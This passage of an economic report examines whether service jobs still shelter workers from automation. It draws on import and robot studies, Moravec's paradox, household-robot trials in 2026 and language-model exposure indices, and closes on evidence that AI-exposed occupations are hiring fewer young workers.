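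These results count jobs, and Bloom and colleagues say they could not tell whether the workers who lost factory jobs got the service jobs. One of their checks suggests that many did not. In household surveys, which count people where they live, exposure to imports went with higher unemployment and fewer residents in work, even though the number of jobs in those places had not fallen. They suspect that more people were commuting in from outside, especially to the educated coastal areas.

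Earlier research on Chinese imports had found no gains in service jobs that offset the loss of factory jobs. Bloom and colleagues traced the disagreement to three measurement choices: which industry codes to use, whether to compare imports with the number of workers or with the size of the market, and whether to start the analysis in 2000. They don't claim the earlier choices were wrong, so the size of the offset before 2010 is quite uncertain. But it matters less to the claim that service work is a refuge than who got the jobs.

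When a plant switches from manufacturing to services, the records that Autor and colleagues used would show workers who stay there as moving out of manufacturing. An assembler would be counted this way if her plant stopped making electrical goods and began designing them. Net moves between sectors came to 14% of the manufacturing decline, and the share should have been much higher if most switching plants had kept their staff. Autor and colleagues infer that firms shifting into services mostly hired other people for the new work.

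This seems plausible, since a designer needs different skills from an assembler, but part of the gap may come from differences between the samples. Autor and colleagues excluded the commuting zone that contains Silicon Valley because its growth in highly paid jobs made it an outlier. Bloom and colleagues included it, and nearly all the switching they found was by plants in a group of industries that includes computers, electronics and machinery.

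The two studies' findings on pay also appear to conflict. Bloom and colleagues found that nearly all the service gains were at workplaces with high pay for their industry, while Autor and colleagues found the gains mostly in industries with low pay. Both can be true, because a restaurant can pay well compared with other restaurants and still be in a low-paying industry. The periods also differ, since most of the service growth that Autor and colleagues measured came after 2010.

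### Robots in German factories

The closest test of the refuge claim uses data on robots instead of imports. It comes from Germany, which used far more industrial robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records to follow German workers from 1994 to 2014. They calculated each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed per worker. The research on Chinese imports used a similar method, with import growth in place of robots.

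Dauth and colleagues estimate that each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more jobs in the rest of the local economy, so total employment barely changed. These estimates are imprecise. Under the more cautious of their two methods for calculating uncertainty, neither the factory loss nor the service gain is distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

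Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy, such as IT, security and cleaning, and hardly any were in hotels, restaurants or hairdressing. Robots in car plants drove the gain. A carmaker that becomes more productive can sell more cars abroad and then needs more help from local suppliers. Part of the gain may also be outsourcing. If a factory dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, service employment goes up even though the amount of cleaning stays the same.

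Newcomers again took most of the service jobs. People who first entered the labour market after 1994 accounted for 78% of the net gain outside manufacturing, and workers from other regions for another 29%. These shares add up to more than 100% because other groups made small negative contributions. Former manufacturing workers from the same region contributed nothing to this gain. If anything, slightly fewer of them worked in local services where there were more robots.

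Unlike many of the Americans, these workers often didn't need to move into service jobs. Robots made manufacturing workers more likely to still be at their original plant 20 years later. Three-quarters of this effect came from people changing occupation within the plant, typically to less routine, better-paid work. The plants adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people, which accounted for about 53% of the decline in manufacturing jobs. Young people in regions with more robots became more likely to get a university degree and less likely to do an apprenticeship.

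Dauth and colleagues also followed the earnings of individual manufacturing workers who were 22 to 44 years old in 1994. Robots had little effect on their average earnings, but workers who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to change plants, switch industries or leave manufacturing lost a significant amount. Plants may have kept their most capable people, so this gap might overstate how much leaving reduced a worker's earnings. However, the measurable differences between stayers and leavers were no larger in regions with many robots.

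German institutions probably helped. Workers' tendency to stay at the same plant was twice as strong in regions with above-median union membership, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs there was about a third as large as elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues caution that these regions may differ in other ways too.

### What carries over from imports to automation

When imports force a furniture factory to close, its cleaners and accountants lose their jobs too, and no employer is left to retrain the staff. A factory that buys robots still makes its product, perhaps more of it, and can move a welder to another job in the same building. Workers can therefore adjust to automation in a way that import competition often rules out, so the American estimates of job losses from imports shouldn't be applied to automation.

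Robots affected total employment differently in Germany and the United States. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced both employment and wages in American commuting zones. Dauth and colleagues, who based their method on that work, found that manufacturing job losses in Germany were about half as large and that, unlike in the United States, other local jobs made up for them.

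Service jobs went to people starting their careers more than to displaced factory workers. This finding is more likely to carry over because it appears in both countries, for imports and for robots, in records that follow individual people. Service employment grew mainly because young people and newcomers started their careers there, and more than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people starting in factories.

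Some displaced factory workers clearly moved into service jobs, often for less pay. The data cover the jobs people ended up in, not the ones they applied for, so they don't prove that the others couldn't get service work. A 58-year-old machinist, for example, may have preferred early retirement to a job in a nursing home. The condition that displaced workers can get service jobs held in part, but growth in service employment is poor evidence for it.

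For employment to shift into services through new entrants, services must also keep hiring beginners. American hospitals, schools and shops hired them in the 2010s. If language models reduce that hiring, young people will have fewer places to start and will compete for them with displaced office workers.

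## Moravec's paradox and the automation of conversation

Language models can take over entry-level service work largely because they can hold a conversation, an ability most economists of the 2000s and 2010s didn't expect machines to have. They usually grouped talking to people with cleaning a room or lifting a patient as things machines couldn't do. Two ideas supported this view, one from robotics and one from philosophy.

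The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Erdil (2024) illustrates this in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*: computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which hardly anyone can do in their head, but they could not mark out every cat in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s.

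Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and balancing for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made brains extremely good at these skills, and people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, which makes it feel hard and also makes it easier for a machine to match them. If this is right, the older a skill is, the harder it should be to build into a machine. Reading faces and judging motives would then be hard to automate, like walking, because animals did both long before anyone did algebra.

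The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict anything. He describes it as a statement about "what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on". Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hopeless for both, and leaving those out could create the appearance of a paradox. Erdil claims only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI, which is easier to defend.

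Economists relied more on Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell than on Moravec's paradox. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this idea Polanyi's paradox and argued that it made tasks as different as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph hard to automate.

Autor preferred Polanyi's paradox to Moravec's because it also explains why reasoning was easy to automate. People invented arithmetic and formal logic as sets of explicit rules, so programmers only had to copy them. Physical skill, common sense and spoken language evolved instead, and nobody wrote their rules down. Both paradoxes therefore implied that conversation would be hard to automate. Autor knew that computer scientists were trying to get around the problem with machines that learned from human examples, but he thought the challenges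 remained immense.

### Dexterity and conversation in one category

Autor defined manual tasks as those requiring "situational adaptability, visual and language recognition, and in-person interactions", such as cleaning, serving food and looking after people at home. Autor and Dorn likewise cited both physical dexterity and flexible communication to explain why computers couldn't replace workers in service occupations. Combining the two abilities didn't make their forecasts less accurate while machines had neither, because either one was enough to protect a waiter's job from automation.

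*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming 2015, published in a journal in 2017) extended the argument to better-paid work. Deming used a government survey of what each occupation requires and found that jobs demanding a lot of social skill grew by 9.3 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs heavy in mathematics but light on social contact shrank by about 3 points. Managers, teachers, nurses and lawyers were among the fastest-growing professional jobs. Deming argued that computers were poor substitutes for people in such work because dealing with others takes tacit knowledge and theory of mind, the ability to infer what people think or want from their behaviour.

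Deming's data are good evidence that employers value social skill, but they don't measure what machines can do. His account could be true even if a machine could answer a firm's phones. In his model, social skill raises wages because it makes cooperating with colleagues easier. Two consultants who work well together can divide a project so each does the part they are better at. Deming also found that the same worker earned more after moving to a more social occupation, and that this gain was larger for people with better social skills.

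An essay in The American Conservative recounts an example of Autor's that shows how much the argument depended on the technology of the time. On some technical support lines, a person who knows nothing about the problem reads out troubleshooting steps chosen by a computer, which frustrates callers. Autor's point was that splitting a job between a machine that supplies the knowledge and a person who does the talking can make the service worse. A language model can do both parts, so the employer no longer has to split the job.

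### Why text was enough for conversation

A language model learns to converse by predicting words. Suppose a transcript contains the complaint "It's been three weeks and still nothing", followed by a clerk's reply. During training, the network receives the text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, the training program calculates a penalty:

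penalty = −log *p*

A probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. The program then adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. To predict the clerk's reply well, the network has to represent that the customer is waiting for something, even though the complaint never mentions a delivery.

Text works well as training data because a transcript of a written conversation records everything a clerk did for the customer. A video of someone folding a shirt leaves out much of the action, such as how hard the fingers pressed and when they felt the cloth slip. Even a perfect recording would not be enough, because a robot with different hands and joints needs different movements. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes a research project that pooled more than a million recordings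 of movements from 22 types of robot. That is a large collection for robotics but tiny compared with the text on the internet.

Robotics companies are trying to close the gap. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is building a dataset of human behaviour called Index. The dataset grows by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording around the clock, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *Project Go-Big* describes how Figure also used human video, without robot demonstrations, to teach a robot to find its way through cluttered homes on spoken command. However, navigating a room is much easier to learn from video than picking up objects.

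Data from the web also helps robots a little. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained versions of its model with and without different kinds of data. Its robot succeeded with unfamiliar objects 94% of the time when trained on all the data, 74% without the web data, and 31% without one set of data from other robots. For familiar objects, web data made almost no difference. A robot can apparently learn from the web what an object is, but it still needs examples of robots handling things.

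### Has the paradox reversed?

Some people call the rise of language models a reversal of Moravec's paradox, which fairly describes the order in which automation has reached different jobs. Machines replaced people in factories first, and many of the jobs that grew afterwards involved talking, writing or deciding things. Language models are now reaching those jobs before robots reach cleaning and lifting. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 work tasks and found management and science jobs the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. However, Schaal designed the scores around Moravec's paradox, so they show what the paradox implies for today's jobs but can't confirm it.

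"Reversal" misdescribes what Moravec claimed, though. He observed that computers did well at things adults find difficult and badly at things small children find easy. He would have predicted a program that can draft a contract and a robot that can't reliably make a bed. The Vox article *AI is coming for the laptop class* takes this view. It reports that after two years of work, OpenAI's robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube only 20 to 60% of the time, depending on how scrambled the cube was, while even early versions of the company's language models could compete with people on some tasks. If this reading is right, the paradox still holds, and the economists' mistake was to group conversation with movement.

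This seems the better reading, but it leaves a problem for the evolutionary explanation, which implies that social skills, being old, should have been among the last that machines acquired. Language is much younger than eyesight, and writing younger still, which could explain why written conversation, like algebra, was easier to automate than walking. But age doesn't explain why computers learned to recognise animals by sight, a very old skill, in the 2010s from large collections of labelled photographs. The number of recorded examples seems to predict what machines can learn better than the age of the skill does. If a lack of recordings is what protects physical work, that protection is less secure than age would be, because companies can record more of the work.

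### Household robots in late 2026

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Yet, as Robohub points out, no robot can reliably do a whole load of laundry, from sorting the clothes to ironing them. Laundry is harder for a robot than running on a flat, predictable track because clothes change shape whenever it touches them.

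The most systematic assessment is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. It reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in February 2026, excluding remote-controlled robots. Robots that mainly had to move were already delivering meals and inspecting pipelines, while robots that had to handle objects worked commercially only in controlled places such as warehouses. Handling objects takes more precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

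Laundry folding was one of the two household tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robots at least ten times as long as a person. DYNA Robotics did better by folding only simple, uniform things. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed a quality check. No robot had yet cleaned a whole kitchen or taken a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin and tied it.

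Figure published a harder test in September 2026. It sent robots into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials. According to 华尔街见闻, a robot that put away 12 of 13 toys failed, as did one that needed a person to step in for safety. The robots had practised the same three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether they could cope with new rooms and objects, not whether they could learn a new chore.

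Companies have also begun to put robots in front of customers. In June 2026, the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots were in household trials in China. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one of them serving bread and reheated fried chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment. *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that six robots ran a Shanghai store for 24 hours in November, though two did poorly. Both events were partly publicity, and neither produced a success rate that can be compared with Figure's.

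A San Francisco start-up, Tau Robotics, cleans the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour. It usually sends two robots, but a person operates each one remotely with some help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). So far this service has moved the cleaners out of the house without replacing them. If the $30 pays for both robots, it leaves at most $15 an hour for each operator, so the company is probably losing money or hiring operators where wages are lower.

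### Three jobs, task by task

The difference between conversation and dexterity is easier to see inside particular jobs.

| Job | Task | Main ability | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | Work out what the caller wants | Conversation | Language models can do it |
| Call-centre agent | Find the order and issue a refund | Using software | AI agents can do it |
| Hotel cleaner | Make the bed | Dexterity | Robots can do it in some unfamiliar rooms, but often fail |
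| Hotel cleaner | Clean the bathroom | Dexterity | Robots can wipe surfaces, but struggle with whole rooms |
| Hotel cleaner | Vacuum the floor | Navigation | Robots already do it commercially |
| Home health aide | Chat, and remind the client to take medicine | Conversation | Language models can do it |
| Home health aide | Cook a simple meal | Dexterity | Robots can heat and serve prepared food |
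| Home health aide | Help the client wash, dress and get out of bed | Dexterity and safe physical contact | Household robot tests have not included it |

Call-centre work doesn't require a body, so any protection it still has from automation must come from something else, such as the errors that AI agents make, customers who insist on a person, or laws that require one.

Hotel cleaners are in nearly the opposite position. They talk to guests now and then, but a hotel that automated all those conversations would still need almost as many cleaners. Their main protection is the dexterity their work requires, and that protection may be weaker in a hotel than in a private home. A hotel has hundreds of nearly identical rooms with the same beds and towels, so a robot could practise on the same objects it would handle. But speed matters more in a hotel, because the room has to be ready before the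 next guest arrives, whereas a robot that takes all afternoon to tidy an empty house can still be useful to its owner.

A home health aide does both kinds of work, often at the same moment. The aide asks how the client slept while helping them into a shirt. A language model could do much of the talking, perhaps at any hour of the day, but the agency would still have to send someone to help with the shirt. Automating half of an aide's tasks therefore wouldn't halve the number of aides. (Nursing homes already use some robots, mostly alongside their staff.)

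### Driving as an early exception

Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to have little effect on manual tasks such as truck driving, and driving in city traffic was a standard example of tacit knowledge. Yet Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several US cities, and its published safety studies have found that the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Rivière and Denain count driverless taxis among the most mature uses of robots, though the cars still work only in limited areas and sometimes with people monitoring them.

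In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company paused its driverless rides nationwide.

Driving is physical work and a large occupation, yet it is already being automated in at least some cities. It was probably the easiest manual work to automate, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a cleaner has to touch nearly everything. The Cruise accident shows that driverless cars, even if they are safer than human drivers on average, can mishandle an unusual situation that most drivers would understand at once. A regulator may then suspend the whole fleet, whereas it wouldn't take all human drivers off the road because one made a mistake.

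### What would end the protection of physical work

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats the question as one of computing costs. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. An employer saves money by using the machine once α times the price of computing falls below the wage. The model assumes that α is modest for mental tasks, far larger for most physical ones and infinite for a few. Cheaper computing would then bring one physical task after another within reach, but never the last few.

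Figure's experiment suggests that data may matter more than it does in the model. Figure compared two versions of its system that had the same design and the same training on the three chores. The version that had first learned from the Index recordings succeeded in 56% of trials, and the other in 9%. Better data could therefore make robots useful well before cheaper computing would.

Reliability could also improve faster than one would expect from the overall success rates. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. To clear the room 56% of the time, it has to succeed with each toy about 96% of the time. If it improved to 99% per toy, it would clear the room 87% of the time.

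The robot's price is less of an obstacle. The humanoid Neo costs $20,000 to buy or $500 a month to rent, and $500 would pay for only about 17 hours of Tau's cleaning service. Rivière and Denain think a robot costing about $20,000 could find a large consumer market if it folded laundry and cleaned by itself with more than 90% reliability.

Human supervision is a bigger cost. Say a robot takes four times as long as a cleaner and needs a remote operator for a share *h* of that time. Replacing an hour of the cleaner's work then takes 4*h* hours of the operator's, so the robot saves labour only if *h* is below a quarter. At Tau, *h* is still 1. A company can still save money before it saves labour if its operators live where wages are low. Autor noted in 2014 that cleaning was hard to outsource because someone had to do it on the spot, "at least for now". Remote control could expose cleaners to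 the offshoring that has taken jobs from Phoenix's call centres, even if robots never learn to clean by themselves.

Care that involves touching people needs much higher reliability than housework. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%, and a worker can deal with the occasional dropped parcel. At 99.9%, a robot that helped a client in or out of bed four times a day would fail about three times every two years, and any of those failures could break the client's hip.

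## Which service jobs are exposed to language models

A call-centre agent's work is nearly all conversation and software, while a home health aide's is mostly physical. To compare hundreds of occupations this way, researchers need a rule for deciding which tasks a language model can help with. Many use the rule in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

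Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. They asked of each task whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted the tasks into three groups:

- E1: a language model alone would halve the time.
- E2: a language model would halve the time only with extra software built around it.
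- E0: neither would.

A job's exposure score, between 0 and 1, is then

score = share of E1 tasks + ½ × share of E2 tasks

Take two invented jobs with ten equally important tasks each.

| | Customer service agent | Home health aide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 tasks | 5, such as explaining a bill | 1, writing up the visit |
| E2 tasks | 4, such as issuing a refund | 1, rearranging the week's visits |
| E0 tasks | 1, inspecting a returned kettle | 8, such as helping the client wash |
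| Score | 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70 | 0.1 + 0.1/2 = 0.15 |

If all ten tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for the exposed ones, the agent's score of 0.70 translates into a saving of 25% of the working day with a language model alone and 45% with the extra software, not 70%. The aide saves 5% or 10%. A call centre with 100 such agents could then answer the same number of calls with 75 or 55 of them, while a care agency with 100 aides would still need at least 90. The savings could be larger, because a task gets the same label whether AI halves the time or does all of it.

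Eloundou and colleagues chose an exposure score that does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. A consultant who writes reports twice as fast with a language model can have the same score as a clerk whose employer no longer needs a clerk. The score also does not account for demand, which may grow as reports get cheaper.

The number of highly exposed workers depends largely on how one counts additional software. In the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The figure was as high as 49% with additional software and other kinds of generative AI included. The headline estimate of 19% gives half weight to tasks that need additional software (E2). Much of that software didn't exist in early 2023, and the raters were judging models older than GPT-4. AI agents can now issue refunds, so the half weight probably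 understates the exposure of customer service today.

### Frey and Osborne's ranking

Ten years earlier, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known ranking of jobs by their risk of automation, had treated social skill as one of the main obstacles for machines. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations with the help of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine ratings of each job, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

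Frey and Osborne famously estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. They thought machines could take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not forecast how many jobs would actually be lost.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) predicted that machines would struggle with negotiation, persuasion and care, even when people only exchanged typed messages. No program in an annual chat contest had yet convinced the judges that it was human. A dishwasher's job therefore looked easier to automate than a public relations specialist's.

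*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares these probabilities with a newer score that Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in 2024. An occupation scores higher if people bring more of its activities to Copilot and if Copilot helps with them more successfully. The table shows nine of the service jobs that the paper matched across the two measures.

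| Occupation | Probability of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Copilot score | Change in employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.97 | 0.37 | +1% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | 0.01 | −8% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Massage therapists | 0.54 | 0.01 | −10% |
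| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | 0.35 | +26% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

The two scores are on different scales, so only the order of the jobs is comparable. Frey and Osborne considered dishwashers and cleaners more at risk than customer service representatives, but dishwashers and cleaners rank far below the representatives on the Copilot score. Writers moved from last of these nine jobs to second. Telemarketers rank fairly high on both lists. Their work takes little social skill, which partly explains their older rank, and it consists of talking, which explains their newer one.

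Frey and Osborne admitted that the high probabilities of automation for many service and sales jobs were surprising at first sight. They explained that cashiers and telemarketers deal with people without needing much social intelligence, and that sales of household robots were growing by about 20% a year. Telemarketing employment has since collapsed, but household robots still can't reliably clean a bathroom.

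Restaurant servers illustrate a weakness of the method. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, Frey and Osborne had labelled servers as not automatable, and their program then gave the job a 94% chance of automation. They intended the program to correct mistaken labels, but here the original label looks more accurate. Nine general ratings probably can't capture the skills needed to carry hot plates through a crowded room and remember who ordered each dish.

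### Exposure across the service sector

The service sector includes some of the most exposed industries and some of the least. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) applied the E0, E1 and E2 labels to 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted the tasks from each advertisement and another labelled them.

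| Industry | Average exposure score |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.584 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.548 |
| Information | 0.545 |
| All advertisements | 0.396 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.292 |
| Retail | 0.289 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.239 |

All six industries are services, but insurance clerks work in one of the most exposed industries in the economy, while hotel cleaners work in the least exposed of the six. Language models therefore undermine the technical case for service work as a refuge from automation much more for office services than for low-paid service occupations.

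One advertisement in the sample, for a shop assistant, scored 0.07. Monitoring the stock was the only one of its seven tasks that counted as exposed, and only with extra software. Answering customers' questions and resolving their complaints were both labelled E0, or not exposed, although these are among the main things a language model can do for a call centre. The label makes sense for a customer standing in the shop, but customers can also ask a chatbot from home, and then the shop needs fewer people to answer questions. Exposure scores are based on the assumption that people will keep getting a service in the same place and in the same way.

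Exposure also changes as employers rewrite jobs. The average score in the advertisements peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline from late 2023 onwards to employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 39% to changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. Some of the decline may have little to do with AI, because the average began to fall months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But if a bank stops asking its analysts to draft routine summaries, their exposure changes even though their job title stays the same, and a fixed score for "analyst" would not reflect that.

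### What people already use AI for

A task that AI could speed up may still be done as before because of laws, old software or the need for someone to check the result. Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026) gives authorising drug refills as an example. Eloundou and colleagues rated this task as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use its Claude models for it.

Anthropic built a measure of observed exposure. It counts a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A covered task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only helps. An occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

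Nicastro's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI* reprints a table in which computer programmers have the highest coverage of about 800 occupations (74.5%), followed by customer service representatives (70.1%) and data entry keyers. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, were in occupations with no measurable coverage.

The 70.1% figure matches the score of the invented agent above only by coincidence. The measure counts the whole task of answering complaints as covered once enough companies use Claude for it, even if people still answer most complaints. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI handles 70% of customer service. The measure also leaves out every company that uses another developer's models, which could make coverage look lower than it is.

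In most occupations, people use language models for far fewer tasks than is technically possible. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but observed use of Claude covered only 33%. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed as exposed, so the theoretical ratings seem to identify the right tasks.

Observed use may also be a better guide to future employment than theoretical exposure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 0.6 percentage points less growth to 2034 for every additional ten percentage points of an occupation's observed exposure. Anthropic found no such relationship with the theoretical score alone. Because this compares exposure with a forecast rather than actual employment, it mainly shows that analysts at Anthropic and the Bureau have concerns about the same jobs.

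The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure. Service jobs with no exposure to language models therefore tend to pay the least, so anyone who has to leave an exposed job for one of them may earn less.

### Whether exposure predicts job loss

Between 2019 and 2024, exposed occupations did no worse than others overall. Broady and colleagues found that total employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. The pandemic explains some of this difference, because it closed hotels and restaurants while office staff worked from home. Massage therapists, for example, lost a tenth of their jobs for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

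Frey and Osborne's probabilities look slightly better on this test. Employment grew by an average of 8% in their low-risk occupations and fell by 6% in the medium-risk group and 3% in the high-risk group. These averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size. Without fashion models, whose number more than doubled, the average fall in the high-risk group would also have been about 6%.

Unemployment figures show no sign of widespread displacement either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, used a different exposure score to compare the most and least exposed fifths of workers. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed and 0.85 points among the least exposed. Anthropic found no clear increase in unemployment among exposed workers, but estimated that its method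 could only detect a difference of about one percentage point or more.

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three. In August 2026 they published a revision with data up to June, which they summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

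Researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% gap combines both changes (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below 1), so nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than from job losses in the exposed ones.

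Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had grown out of the age group by June 2026. A company that dismissed nobody but hired no young people would have almost no workers under 26 by then, so a fall of 11% suggests that employers were still hiring young people, but fewer of them. German factories that bought robots also shrank mainly through reduced hiring.

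Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so even a large gap among them barely affects total employment. The gap matters more to whether service work is still a refuge from automation, because services had absorbed labour mainly by hiring beginners.

Exposure alone can't explain why the young are affected most, because senior jobs were more exposed than junior ones in the advertisements that Wang and colleagues studied, with average scores of 0.582 and 0.426. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the effect also depends on the kind of knowledge a job requires. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models learn well, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. For example, a new insurance clerk knows mostly what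 is in the manual, while an experienced one can also tell when a claim looks odd.

How people use AI also seems to matter. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work with it. A score that doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation will therefore group shrinking occupations with growing ones.

### Customer service agents and home health aides

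The same payroll records allow a comparison of customer service representatives and home health aides, which are at opposite ends of the ranking. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and his colleagues work, publishes a separate employment series for each job on a dashboard it updates monthly.

According to the update of 21 October 2026, employment of customer service representatives had fallen noticeably since November 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, but had grown in all older age groups. Employment of software developers, another highly exposed occupation, showed a similar pattern.

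Home health aides are in the two groups of occupations least exposed to language models, and among them employment grew most for workers aged 22 to 25. A young person looking for a first service job in 2026 was therefore finding fewer openings in phone work and more in home care.

If language models were replacing beginners in conversational work, one would expect these opposite trends, but other forces could also produce them. An ageing population needs more home care regardless of AI, and companies can move call-centre jobs abroad. In experiments, AI assistants help inexperienced call-centre agents more than experienced ones, which could make beginners more worth hiring or easier to do without.

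The number of older representatives in the dashboard has grown even though the national number of full-time representatives has fallen since 2023. This may be partly because the dashboard includes only companies that stayed with ADP for five years. If a call centre closes, or a company hands its customer service to a new contractor, the lost jobs don't appear in the data. Workers also move into the older groups as they age, so those groups can grow even if companies hire nobody new.

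### Explanations other than AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so part of it may be due to a poor job market for graduates rather than AI. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

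Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and hiring in exposed occupations began to decline between those dates. Many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their fullest set of controls, the decline among young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. According to the dashboard, the earlier part of the divergence was mostly due to causes other than AI.

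Interest rates can't easily explain the later widening, because the gap kept growing until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work.

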